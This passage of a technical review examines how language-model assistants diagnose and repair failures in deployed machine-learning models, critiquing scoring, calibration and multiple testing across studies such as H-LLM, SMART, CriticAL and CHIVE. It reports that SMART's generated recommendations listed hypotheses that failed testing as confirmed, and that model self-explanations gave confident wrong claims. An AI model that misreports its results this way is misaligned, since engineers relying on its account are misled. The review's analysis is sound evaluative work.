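| 5% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.52 |

This advantage seems to come from the ability to remove corrupted data rather than from the diagnosis. Rauba and colleagues note that removal was always the best repair, and none of the competing methods could do it. A fixed rule, such as deleting every record with a value more than five standard deviations from the old mean, might have done as well without any diagnosis, but the study doesn't include one.

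The repairs also did not depend on knowing which column was corrupted. One printed list of candidate repairs has a cut-off for each of the eight variables, including age above 188, body mass index above 94 and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) above 21.6. One of these filters would catch the corruption whichever column the experimenters had chosen, and testing the filters on the backtesting window would identify it. The deployed model would then recover even if the assistant had ranked the corrupted column last.

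An ablation study, which switches off one part of H-LLM at a time, suggests that the diagnosis was useful. Accuracy was 76% with the full system and 52% with no self-healing. It was also 52% without the diagnosis stage, because the assistant then proposed repairs that made no sense. A better test of the diagnosis would have been to feed in a wrong one and see whether the repairs got worse. When the system did not test the repairs on data, accuracy was 62%. In a related experiment, the untested choice was the repair that the assistant had listed first. These results suggest that the assistant often listed a good repair but did not reliably put it first.

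The five-dataset study is more convincing about diagnosis. Rauba and colleagues took public data on flights, poker hands, weather, electricity prices and forest types, and multiplied randomly chosen columns by a constant. To reverse the change, H-LLM had to identify the right columns and roughly the right factor, because dividing an intact column would do harm. With a factor of 5, accuracy was 0.73 on the forest data, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative, and 0.70 on the poker data, compared with 0.47. The gain on the flight data was small, from 0.53 to 0.56.

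However, this fault is so easy to detect that a few lines of ordinary code could find it. Multiplying a whole column by 5 also multiplies its mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles by 5, and the prompt includes all seven of these statistics.

The benefit of a diagnosis also depends on the deployed model. On corrupted weather data, H-LLM improved on an unrepaired model by 30 percentage points for linear discriminant analysis but by only 4 for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The same diagnosis can therefore lead to a large or small improvement, depending on how much the fault harmed the model.

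### Scoring the diagnosis itself

Only one group of experiments compares H-LLM's diagnoses with the truth. Rauba and colleagues corrupted a single column, asked for a probability for each of the eight, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer and the truth. If P is the truth and Q is the assistant's answer, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)]

where the sum runs over the columns z. The truth gives probability 1 to the corrupted column and 0 to the rest, so only one term survives and the score is −log Q(true column). Lower is better.

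| Probability given to the corrupted column | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.125 (uniform guess) | 2.08 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 |

The paper doesn't state which distribution comes first in the KL divergence formula. If the assistant's answer comes first, the formula divides by zero whenever an uncorrupted column receives any probability, so every answer that doesn't put all its probability on the corrupted column scores infinity. The experimenters therefore probably used the table's order, unless they replaced the zeros with small numbers. Rauba and colleagues also write that the divergence is highest for a uniform answer, which is true of entropy, their measure of certainty, but not of KL divergence. An assistant that gives the corrupted column a probability of 0.05 scores worse than one that gives every column the same probability.

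The score fell as the experimenters corrupted more values or multiplied them by a larger factor. The paper's example for a stronger fault is an answer that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the corrupted column and 0.2 to the next, which scores 0.92. Like the Brier score, this measure is strictly proper, so an average well below 2.08 would be evidence that the assistant had learned something from the statistics.

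But an average score can't separate accuracy from confidence. Suppose one assistant always gives 0.3 to the corrupted column and 0.1 to each of the others. It ranks the right column first every time, and its score is 1.20. A second assistant always gives 0.93 to one column and 0.01 to each of the others, and picks the right column in three cases out of four. Its average score is 1.21. The scores are nearly equal, although the first assistant is more accurate and badly underconfident while the second is overconfident. An improvement in the score is also ambiguous. If the first assistant raised its probability for the corrupted column from 0.3 to 0.7, its score would drop from 1.20 to 0.36 with no change in its rankings.

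Rauba and colleagues had the individual probabilities, so they could also have reported top-1 accuracy and a calibration error, but they report neither. They also never compare the scores from 1 to 10, or the verbal grades, with the truth. They cite other work that found certain techniques can calibrate a language model's confidence, but they don't test this on H-LLM. Their prompt urges the assistant to be confident, which may make its confidence less calibrated.

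A follow-up experiment corrupts several columns at once and splits the true probability equally among them. The score improved as more columns were corrupted, but so would the score of a uniform guess made with no information, which is log(8/n) when n columns are corrupted: 2.08 for one column, 1.39 for two, 0.69 for four and 0 for all eight. With all eight corrupted, H-LLM received a perfect score for a uniform answer, which Rauba and colleagues acknowledge it gave because it had no information.

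As the share of corrupted values grows, diagnosis improves in the diagnosis study, while accuracy after repair falls in the repair study. The two studies differ in how many columns they corrupt, but the pattern makes sense because heavier corruption is easier to notice and harder to undo. Accuracy after repair would therefore be a misleading measure of diagnostic quality.

### Do the hypotheses come from the data?

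An assistant could also produce a plausible list without using the statistics, because anyone who knows machine learning can guess that outliers, entry errors or a new population may have caused a model to fail. Liu, Yu and He (2025), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested how much language models rely on such prior knowledge when they form hypotheses.

In their tasks, the assistant has to describe what distinguishes two groups, such as real and fake hotel reviews, funny and unfunny Reddit posts, or chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. These tasks are not about data shift. The assistant gets 30 labelled examples in one condition and only a description of the task in the other. It writes five hypotheses, and the researchers measure how accurately each one classifies new cases.

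The examples made almost no difference. Across five datasets, GPT-4o's best hypothesis averaged 68.56% accuracy with examples and 68.62% without. For Qwen2-VL-72B the figures were 63.80% and 64.98%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro they were 64.08% and 64.40%. Nine human judges compared pairs of hypotheses on three of the datasets and slightly preferred those written without examples.

Even when Liu and colleagues swapped the labels of the two groups in the examples, accuracy mostly changed by less than 3 percentage points. The largest drop, on the hotel reviews, was about 4.5 points. If the assistant had taken its hypotheses from the examples, it would have described the wrong group.

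In a smaller experiment, the assistant had to describe positive sentiment from six supposedly positive texts and name the ones that supported its hypothesis. The researchers replaced up to five of the six with negative texts. The assistant kept the same hypothesis and cited only the texts that fitted it, so with five replacements it had one supporting example. This is a concern for H-LLM, because its confidence scores rest on evidence that the assistant selects itself. The assistant can always find a few statistics that support a hypothesis from prior knowledge, just as the negative insulin value supported the hypothesis of data entry errors.

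The result doesn't carry over directly. General knowledge is a good guide to sentiment and fake reviews because they are familiar topics with stable patterns, but it can't reveal which column in a dataset was recently corrupted. In H-LLM's own results, GPT-4's probabilities also moved towards the corrupted column as the fault grew, which shows that it used the statistics when the fault was obvious.

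Prior knowledge probably matters more when faults are subtle, and more for identifying the kind of cause than for locating it. The statistics may be enough to identify glucose as the affected variable, but the assistant could be choosing between a broken sensor and a change of units based on which appears more often in its training data. A simple control would be to show the assistant statistics from two periods with no shift between them and count how often it gives the same hypotheses with the same confidence. Rauba and colleagues report no such control.

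Data did help when the researchers tested hypotheses on labelled cases and fed the best ones back to GPT-4o for refinement. Accuracy then rose to about 70%, whether or not the prompt contained examples. Liu and colleagues conclude that data are useful for selecting hypotheses even where they add little to generating them. H-LLM's ablation shows something similar for repairs.

### Faults planted in training code

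Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) used a larger set of known faults, from deep learning, in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*. They gave GPT-4 the code of neural networks that performed badly and asked what was wrong. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4 read code instead of summary statistics, and the researchers excluded faults in the training data. But the task was still to explain a drop in performance with a ranked list of causes.

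The researchers tested 13 planted faults, such as a wrong learning rate or loss function, and 9 real ones from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The planted faults came from a collection of 850 faulty models, excluding those with very large or negligible drops in performance. GPT-4 answered each prompt ten times. One researcher matched its answers by hand to a list of 16 fault types.

| | Planted faults | Real faults |
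|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of true faults that GPT-4 named | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Precision: share of named fault types that were true | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Highest recall of four specialized tools | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Perfect recall is easier to achieve with a long list. GPT-4 gave 6.5 answers on average, and for most of the planted faults it named four or five distinct fault types. Five types picked at random from the 16 would include the true one 31% of the time, so GPT-4 did far better than chance. But an engineer who followed its advice would check several correct settings for each faulty one. The prompt asked for an ordered list, but Kim and colleagues did not score the order, because the other tools don't rank their answers, and they report no confidence ratings.

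The same study gives the clearest evidence that a good repair does not require a correct diagnosis. In a separate test, GPT-4 chose new settings to improve each faulty network. Seven of the faults were in a network that sorts Reuters news articles, and they left it with accuracies between 0.28 and 0.67. After GPT-4's repairs, accuracy was 0.81 in all seven cases, close to the original network's 0.82. GPT-4 probably chose settings that generally work for this kind of network, whatever the fault was. In a preliminary test, pointing out the faulty settings in the prompt hardly changed the repairs.

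The language models' repairs of planted faults contained on average only 18% of the changes in the reference fix, yet usually worked about as well, because a network can recover in many ways. Kim and colleagues searched for alternative fixes and found an average of 69 per planted fault that matched or beat the known one. When they also accepted these alternatives as correct diagnoses, GPT-4's recall on real faults rose from 0.62 to 0.79, so part of its apparent error came from too narrow a set of accepted answers.

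### Newer assistants

GPT-4 is several generations old, so H-LLM's results probably understate what current assistants can do. No one seems to have published a repeat of its diagnosis study with a newer assistant. The closest recent experiments test only parts of the task.

*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) uses GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to detect anomalies in sensor readings. Prompts with descriptive statistics mostly gave the best results, and prompts with only raw readings gave the worst, which supports H-LLM's use of summaries. At best, the model came close to matching a simple rule-based method. It also flagged a spike in airflow just because the value was extreme, even though it had reference data and an expert would have recognized normal summer demand for cooling. Flagging extreme values produces correct answers in an experiment where the planted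 fault is always an extreme value.

*Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (2026) is closer to H-LLM in that it uses language models to detect a sensor fault and restore the deployed model. A single-agent system raised the F1 score from 0.480 to 0.676 after the fault, and a multi-agent system raised it from 0.495 to 0.667. Like the earlier figures, these measure recovery, so they have the same weakness as evidence about diagnosis.

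*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests the most recent assistants. An agent learns the rules of an environment by trial and error, and the experimenters then change a rule without warning. This resembles an outcome shift, except that the performance that drops is the agent's own. Gemini-3.8-Flash recognized the change in 64% of cases, GPT-6-Sol in 48% and the smaller GPT-6-Luna in 10%. None fully recovered its earlier accuracy. H-LLM's assistant doesn't have to notice that something has gone wrong, because its prompt states this.

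Models that went back and tested the environment more often tended to recognize more changes, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the eight models. GPT-6-Luna made fewer than one such test on average, compared with about ten for Gemini-3.8-Flash. With so few models, the correlation may partly reflect general ability, and it was weaker within a single model, at 0.37.

### How planted faults differ from real ones

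Most of the faults in H-LLM's experiments are large and affect single columns. If an experimenter multiplies 5% of the hospital's glucose values by ten, the mean rises from 100 to 145, the standard deviation from 15 to about 200, and the maximum to well over 1,000. An assistant only has to find the column whose statistics changed. But if two conditions start to occur together more often, the mean, standard deviation and maximum of every column can stay the same.

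The simulated patients make the search easier still, because the simulation draws each measurement independently. When the experimenters corrupt one column, the other seven don't change. In real patients, glucose, HbA1c, weight and blood pressure are related, so an influx of older and sicker people would change most columns at once, and the assistant would have to work out which changes had hurt the deployed model.

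The test set *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants several bugs in a machine-learning project, anywhere from data loading to evaluation, then reverts them one at a time until performance returns, to show which ones caused the drop. It grades a repair on recovered performance and on a separate code review, so an agent can't get full marks for a lucky workaround. *DataTrace* also grades the evidence for a diagnosis separately. Both test sets cover faults in code or data pipelines, but not changes in the patients or the disease.

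The study of deep-learning code gives the best indication of how much planted faults inflate an assistant's measured performance, because it includes both planted and real faults. GPT-4's recall was 1.00 on planted faults and 0.62 on real ones. One reason is that each planted case has a single fault, while the real ones have up to five. This explains only part of the gap, because GPT-4 also struggled with one of the two real cases that had a single fault. It identified that fault in only one attempt out of ten, and the other every time. An assistant whose confidence matched its recall on planted faults would overstate its chance of identifying a real one by nearly 40 percentage points.

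## Experiments that check each hypothesis against data

H-LLM tries its repairs on data but never tests the hypotheses behind them. Other systems use a language model to propose where or why a deployed model fails, then use a statistical test or an experiment to choose which proposals to keep. Most of the evidence from these systems is indirect, because they look for weaknesses in a model at one point in time, not for the cause of a fall in accuracy.

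### Why test only a few hypotheses

Software can search for weaknesses without a language model, by measuring accuracy in every possible slice of the data. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, argue that such a search reports many failures that don't exist and misses some that do. (Rauba also led the work on H-LLM.)

Each slice is a separate hypothesis test. At the usual 5% level, a harmless slice has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, so testing 100 harmless slices produces about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A real search would cover far more slices. Ten bins for each of the hospital's eight measurements give 80 slices based on one measurement and 2,800 based on two. If all of these were harmless, testing them would produce about 144 false alarms.

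The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose one slice really is bad, and its expected accuracy is three standard errors below the average.

| Number of slices tested | Threshold for each slice | Chance of detecting the bad slice, if tested |
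|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 32% |

An assistant that narrows 100 slices down to five therefore doubles the chance of detection if the bad slice is among the five. To do better than the full search, it must include the bad slice at least 47% of the time. Five slices picked at random would include it 5% of the time. The argument for using a language model depends on how well it can guess where models fail.

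### How SMART works

SMART, the system that Rauba and colleagues built on this argument, uses GPT-4 in five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the column names, and summary statistics for the records that the deployed model got right and wrong. It proposes hypotheses about where the model does badly and justifies each one.
2. SMART turns each hypothesis into a condition on the data. "Elderly patients", for example, becomes "age 72 or over". Either GPT-4 suggests the cut-off, or a decision tree searches the data for the one that gives the largest gap in accuracy.
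3. A statistical test compares the deployed model's accuracy in the slice with its average accuracy.
4. SMART ranks the hypotheses by p-value and drops those that are not significant.
5. GPT-4 writes a report on the results.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the slice were no different from the rest. In one medical example, two of three hypotheses passed the test.

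| Hypothesis: the model does worse on | Condition | Gap in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Age 72 or over | 0.194 | 0.000 |
| Patients with multiple comorbidities | Two or more | 0.027 | 0.900 |
| Patients under conservative management | Treatment recorded as conservative | 0.200 | 0.000 |

GPT-4's rationale was that interactions between comorbidities (other illnesses a patient has at the same time) could complicate the prediction. This is as plausible as its rationales for the other two hypotheses, so a reader who saw the list before the hypotheses were tested would have had no reason to reject this one.

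### How much the testing helps

On data about British prostate cancer patients, a logistic regression model's accuracy in SMART's top slice differed from its average accuracy by 0.37. The gap was 0.17 when SMART did not test its hypotheses against data, and 0.26 for the best exhaustive search. For XGBoost, the gaps were 0.26 with testing, 0.09 without it and 0.18 for the best search. All gaps were measured on test records that the methods had not used to find the slices.

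Testing may not account for all of the improvement from 0.17 to 0.37, because the version without testing got its cut-offs from GPT-4, while the full version got them from the data. SMART also measures gaps in either direction, so a slice where the model does unusually well can count as a success.

Even so, the results suggest that GPT-4 was better at proposing slices than at ranking them. Of the ten slices it proposed without testing, a mean of 8.45 differed significantly from the average on new British patients, compared with 9.45 for the full system. But the slice it ranked first was often weak. In another comparison, the top untested slice had a gap of 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.23 for the older GPT-3.5. With testing, the gaps rose to 0.40 and 0.34.

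To measure how many real failures SMART misses, Rauba and colleagues simulated a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. They then replaced some of its predictions with random ones in one, two or three subgroups.

| Planted subgroups | Share missed by SMART | Share missed by the best exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

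SMART did best in every setting but still missed more than a third of the subgroups when there were three. The task was also easier than most real ones, because the data had only five columns (gender, race, age, income and education) and a short list of hypotheses can cover them all.

### When general knowledge misleads

Language models may associate some ethnic groups with failure because of their training data. To check whether this affects SMART, the researchers corrupted predictions for either a white or a black minority and counted how often SMART identified the right group. It did so 78% of the time for both groups when they corrupted 1% of the group's predictions, and 98% of the time when they corrupted 5%. The full system was therefore unbiased in this simulation, but GPT-4's proposals may still have been biased, since checking them against data may have removed the biased ones.

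The proposals also depend on meaningful column names. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "feature_4", GPT-4 could only write that the model might fail on this feature if it represented gender. With these labels, SMART found slices with smaller gaps on both prostate cancer datasets in the experiment.

Using the meaning of the columns helps an assistant exclude irrelevant ones. In one test, the researchers generated random loan defaults and random values for columns such as rainfall and music preference. Four exhaustive methods each reported 20 bad slices, the maximum allowed, while SMART reported none. SMART can first use GPT-4 to check whether the columns could plausibly be related to the outcome, and stop if not.

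That judgement can also hide a real fault. Rauba and colleagues give patient ID as an example of a column that a sensible tester would ignore. In the hospital example, the most useful column would be the laboratory identifier. An exhaustive search would find that accuracy was 56% for one laboratory and 86% for the other, though nothing about diabetes suggests that the laboratory should matter. General knowledge is least likely to help with unusual recording faults, which are common causes of failure after deployment.

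Only one of the SMART experiments involves a data shift. The researchers trained a model on British patients and asked GPT-4 to adapt its hypotheses to American patients without seeing their data. On average, 8.85 of ten slices differed significantly from the average in the American data, compared with 9.20 when GPT-4 worked without any testing on British data. With a Bonferroni correction, the two versions tied at 8.35, so testing on British data did not help with American patients. An assistant diagnosing a failure, by contrast, can test its hypotheses on the new data because they have already arrived.

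The recommendations in the last step can also contradict the test results. In a sample report on American patients, three hypotheses passed and two failed, but the recommendations list all five slices as having worse performance. One of the failed hypotheses concerned patients with aggressive tumors, for whom accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher than average, although the difference was not significant. An engineer should therefore read the test results as well as the assistant's account of them.

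### Criticisms as test statistics

Many hypotheses do not describe a slice. An engineer may suspect that one measurement has become more variable, or that extreme values have become more common. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can test such hypotheses by having a language model write the test.

CriticAL works on statistical models that can generate simulated data. GPT-4 Turbo receives the model's code and a description of the dataset, but not the data. It then writes short Python functions that each reduce a dataset to a single number, called a test statistic. One function computes the standard deviation of basement radon readings minus that of first-floor readings.

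CriticAL computes the statistic for the real data and for many datasets simulated from the model. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 3 of 1,000 simulations, the p-value is 0.003. CriticAL then applies the Bonferroni correction. With 24 statistics, the corrected p-value is 24 × 0.003 = 0.072, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. Finally, the language model explains each significant result in words.

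In one experiment, Li and colleagues generated radon levels that depended on the floor of the house and the uranium in the ground. They added two irrelevant columns, county and soil, and gave CriticAL a model that left out the floor. Of its 20 criticisms, five were significant, and four correctly identified the floor. The fifth was that the model did not reproduce the range of radon levels, which was true but didn't reveal the cause. A language model that received the data and predictions directly, with no statistical test, gave generic advice. When another language model revised the radon model using this advice, it often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones.

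The researchers also measured how often CriticAL raises false alarms. They used simulated datasets for which the right answer was known, and had CriticAL propose 24 statistics for each. When the model was correct, the false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, at about 5% for a 5% threshold. When the model was wrong, CriticAL detected the error more often than a standard check of the mean and variance did. For example, if the data had more extreme values than the model predicted, CriticAL proposed measuring kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails of a distribution are.

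This is a form of calibration, but it comes from the statistical test rather than the assistant's stated confidence. It concerns how often a correct model fails the test, and doesn't show how often a significant criticism names the right cause.

A language model used CriticAL's criticisms to revise models that experts had written for real datasets. The revised model outperformed the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets. Other revisions were based on the model's code alone and relied on general knowledge of common modeling mistakes. The revisions that used CriticAL's criticisms were better than these by the same margin on 53% of datasets and worse by it on 29%.

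The same approach could be adapted to a data shift. The hospital could draw many week-sized samples from its old records, compute an assistant's statistic for each, and see where the new week's value falls among them. A function that counts glucose values below 30 would return zero for nearly every old sample and a very large number for the new week.

### Hypotheses about errors on images

Images have no named columns, so an assistant needs another source of possible causes. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses written descriptions such as image captions and radiology reports. The system compares the deployed model's internal representations of images it classified correctly with those of images it got wrong, and calculates the average difference. It then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference. GPT-4o reads only these sentences and proposes attributes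 that the deployed model may rely on.

LADDER checks a proposal by estimating which images have the attribute and comparing the model's accuracy on images with and without it. A group of images counts as a failure if its error rate is at least 10 percentage points higher than the rate for the whole class.

| Type of image | Attribute | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung | Chest tube | About 98% | 31% |
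| Waterbirds | Flying | 97.3% | 68.6% |

Doctors use chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the first result suggests that the deployed model had learned to recognize the treatment instead of the disease. Such a model would fail badly on patients who had not yet been treated.

LADDER can also read metadata. On mammograms, it found a 19.5-point gap between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and a 10-point gap between images whose header settings show low values as black and those whose settings show them as white. The second gap is closer to the hospital's change of units because it concerns how equipment recorded the image rather than the patient.

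Repairs based on the hypotheses worked well. When Ghosh and colleagues retrained the model's last layer on data balanced for each attribute, accuracy for collapsed-lung patients without a chest tube rose from 60.3% to 76.2%. However, LADDER's 10-point rule does not account for the number of images or hypotheses, so a small group could pass it by luck.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, look for failures in models that locate objects in images. Their system collects hypotheses in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests difficulties from general knowledge, such as bicycles at night, and also finds recurring patterns in descriptions of the images. A second model, which can process images, then looks at each object and answers whether it fits a hypothesis. GH-ESD takes the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" and calculates a score:

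score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

This score measures how well an object fits the description, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true. If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, the deployed model should make more errors on objects with higher scores. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in each successive window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

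The system confirmed that detectors mistake some dumpsters for trucks and miss suitcases that will not close. It rejected the plausible idea that very distant cars consistently cause errors, and it had too few examples to decide about cars behind trees.

To score the system, the researchers built a test set in which three experts defined 42 types of failure and annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling examples. On the object-detection part, an average of 73% of the system's ten best-matching examples for each failure were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2, the strongest competing method. HiBug2 combines short tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded".

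| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share that matched a known failure | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Share of known failures found | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The short list was therefore both more accurate and more complete, as expected from the multiple-testing argument. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged the matches in this table. The researchers had also removed every error that did not belong to one of the defined failures, so the system had fewer ways to be wrong than it would have in practice.

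General knowledge contributed most of the accuracy. Hypotheses from knowledge alone scored 62% on the test of ten examples, those from image descriptions alone scored 21%, and the two together scored 73%. The statistical check added less, improving the F1 score for identifying real failures by an average of 3.7% over a simple threshold on the error rate. The check is also lenient, because a hypothesis passes if errors rise steeply in one window, even if they fall elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter version based on rank correlation, which scored 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the original, and remained stable after a correction for multiple testing.

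### What a significant result leaves open

A test can confirm that a model fails on a slice without confirming why. In SMART's medical example, GPT-4 predicted that the model would do worse on elderly patients because they often have comorbidities. The test confirmed a gap of 0.194 for patients aged 72 or over. But the test of comorbidities themselves found a gap of only 0.027, with a p-value of 0.900, so the same data did not support the explanation. An engineer who saw "supported" next to the hypothesis could easily assume that the explanation was supported too.

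LADDER's waterbirds example has a similar problem. The known bias in that dataset is the background, since most waterbirds appear in front of water. Flying is probably correlated with water backgrounds, so the flying hypothesis passes the test even though the deployed model may be responding to the background. The chest tubes are a more convincing cause, but patients with tubes may also have larger lung collapses, which are easier to see.

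A slice with low accuracy may also have nothing to do with a recent drop in overall accuracy. Suppose accuracy for the hospital's elderly patients drops from 75% to 60%, while for everyone else it drops from 90% to 75%. A test of accuracy on the new data alone would flag elderly patients, but their accuracy fell by the same 15 points as everyone else's. SHIFT avoids this error by testing how much each slice's accuracy dropped instead of how low it is now.

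Ranking by p-value can also put a small accuracy gap above a large one, because p-values depend on the size of the slice as well as the size of the gap. If average accuracy is 86%, a 2-point gap among 10,000 patients is nearly six standard errors, while a 15-point gap among 40 patients is fewer than three, so the 2-point gap gets the lower p-value. In SMART's sample report, one supported hypothesis covered 7,749 patients but had an accuracy gap of only about 1 point.

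A p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is false, because that probability also depends on how many of the proposed hypotheses are true. Suppose an assistant proposes 100 hypotheses, and each test detects a true one 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time.

| True hypotheses among the 100 | True ones confirmed | False ones confirmed | Share of confirmed hypotheses that are true |
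|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |

The threshold is the same in both rows, but a confirmed hypothesis from the better assistant is far more reliable. Subtracting the p-value from 1 and reporting the result as confidence would therefore be wrong, and the error would be worst for an assistant that makes poor proposals. Even the 94% is only the probability that the slice really has low accuracy, not the probability that the proposed reason is correct.

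In the hospital, a test would easily confirm low accuracy among patients with glucose values below 30. But a change of units, a broken sensor and a fault that writes near-zero values would all produce that result, so it does little to distinguish between them. The hospital would need an experiment whose outcome depends on the cause.

### Changing the suspected cause

One way to check a hypothesis is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to deployed language models. Its system, CHIVE, investigates unexpected answers to real user requests, though these answers do not necessarily result from a data shift.

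CHIVE first collects 30 answers from the deployed model to each request. An assistant, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior and proposes causes. For each proposed cause, it edits the request, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behavior occurs. It runs 10 to 15 such experiments per case in the evaluation data. In a separate call, the assistant then judges how well the results support its explanation.

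In one case, the deployed model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma often gave the range as 2 to 9. The assistant suspected that the parameter names were misleading. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers to the original request, but in only 1 of 30 after the assistant renamed the parameters to "a" and "b". Only the names in the program changed, so this is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

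Karvonen and colleagues score only predictions about specific edits. They do not treat the assistant's explanations as the truth, because many probably contain errors or miss important causes. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 percentage points or less. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses that the assistant considered worth testing.

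Edits can also give misleading results, because a change to a long request may accidentally alter something else, and there can be several ways to carry out the same described edit. The researchers filtered out claims with either problem, and each filter removed roughly 10%.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read the conversation and state the probability that each claim was true, without running the edit. They tried to help it with three tools that describe the deployed model's internal activity, but none helped it separate real causes from plausible ones. For Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature and the behavior, but those from the most descriptive tool explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims where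 the edit had mattered. The study reports accuracy and AUROC for these probabilities, but not whether they were calibrated.

Proposing the right cause seems easier. In a small experiment, the researchers described four odd behaviors from earlier work to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked each for its top five hypotheses, ten times per behavior. The cause that the earlier researchers had identified came first in 57 of the 80 lists (71%) and was among the first three in 74 (93%). Results varied widely between behaviors, with Opus 4.1 putting the right cause first in all ten lists for two of them but in only two lists for another. Four behaviors are too few to establish a general rate, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Karvonen and colleagues still expect that a leading model can usually produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which would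 make recognizing it the harder problem.

They also trained language models to explain their own behavior using CHIVE's results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of edits, but they misled stronger models because they often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

The hospital can run the same kind of experiment on its diabetes model. An engineer multiplies the affected laboratory's glucose values by 18, which converts them back to the old units, and runs the deployed model again. If accuracy for that laboratory returns from 56% to 86%, a change of units is very likely the cause, because multiplying a broken sensor's output by 18 would not produce correct readings.

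Deleting the low glucose values would be much less informative, because it could restore much of the accuracy whether the cause is a change of units or a broken sensor. Suppose instead that the engineer tries conversion, and that both causes are equally likely beforehand. If conversion works 95% of the time after a change of units but only 5% of the time with a broken sensor, a successful conversion raises the probability of a change of units from 50% to 95%.

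### Whether assistants choose informative experiments

The assistant in such a system has to decide which experiment to run, and most of the evidence so far comes from older models, such as GPT-4 in SMART and GPT-4 Turbo in CriticAL. The best evidence on current assistants comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how efficiently language models choose experiments in AI research.

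TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resistant to adversarial prompts. The assistant under test describes each experiment and interprets the result, but it cannot write or run the code. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every participant, so differences in programming ability do not affect the scores. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours and has a limit of 120 hours overall.

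The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used for comparison. The main measure is how much computing time an assistant needs to reach a given score. If an assistant takes 10 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 20, its multiplier is 2.

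Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on average, although the exact advantage is uncertain. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results with less experimentation, which a diagnostic assistant needs to do when each test takes a lot of computing time.

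But the tasks differ from diagnosis in two ways. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with fast feedback and easily verified results, while a hospital may wait weeks for confirmed diagnoses before it can measure accuracy again. TasteVal also rewards a better final result even if the assistant doesn't understand what produced it. An assistant could score well by trying changes that usually work, as GPT-4 probably did when it repaired the faulty news classifiers.

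## Ranked causes in software and vehicle incidents

Researchers have tested language models on software incidents far more often than on data shift. In both tasks, an assistant receives the symptoms of a failure and returns a ranked list of causes. Some of the software and vehicle studies use real incidents and have engineers judge the answers, which the H-LLM experiments did not. However, the failing system is usually a group of cloud services or a vehicle, the assistant can often read logs and source code, and few of the causes are changes in data. A log entry such as "connection refused" has no equivalent in a table of means and quartiles. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to data shift, but the studies show how ranked diagnoses go wrong and how hard they are to score. None of the studies below compares an assistant's stated confidence with its accuracy.

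### Driverless mining trucks

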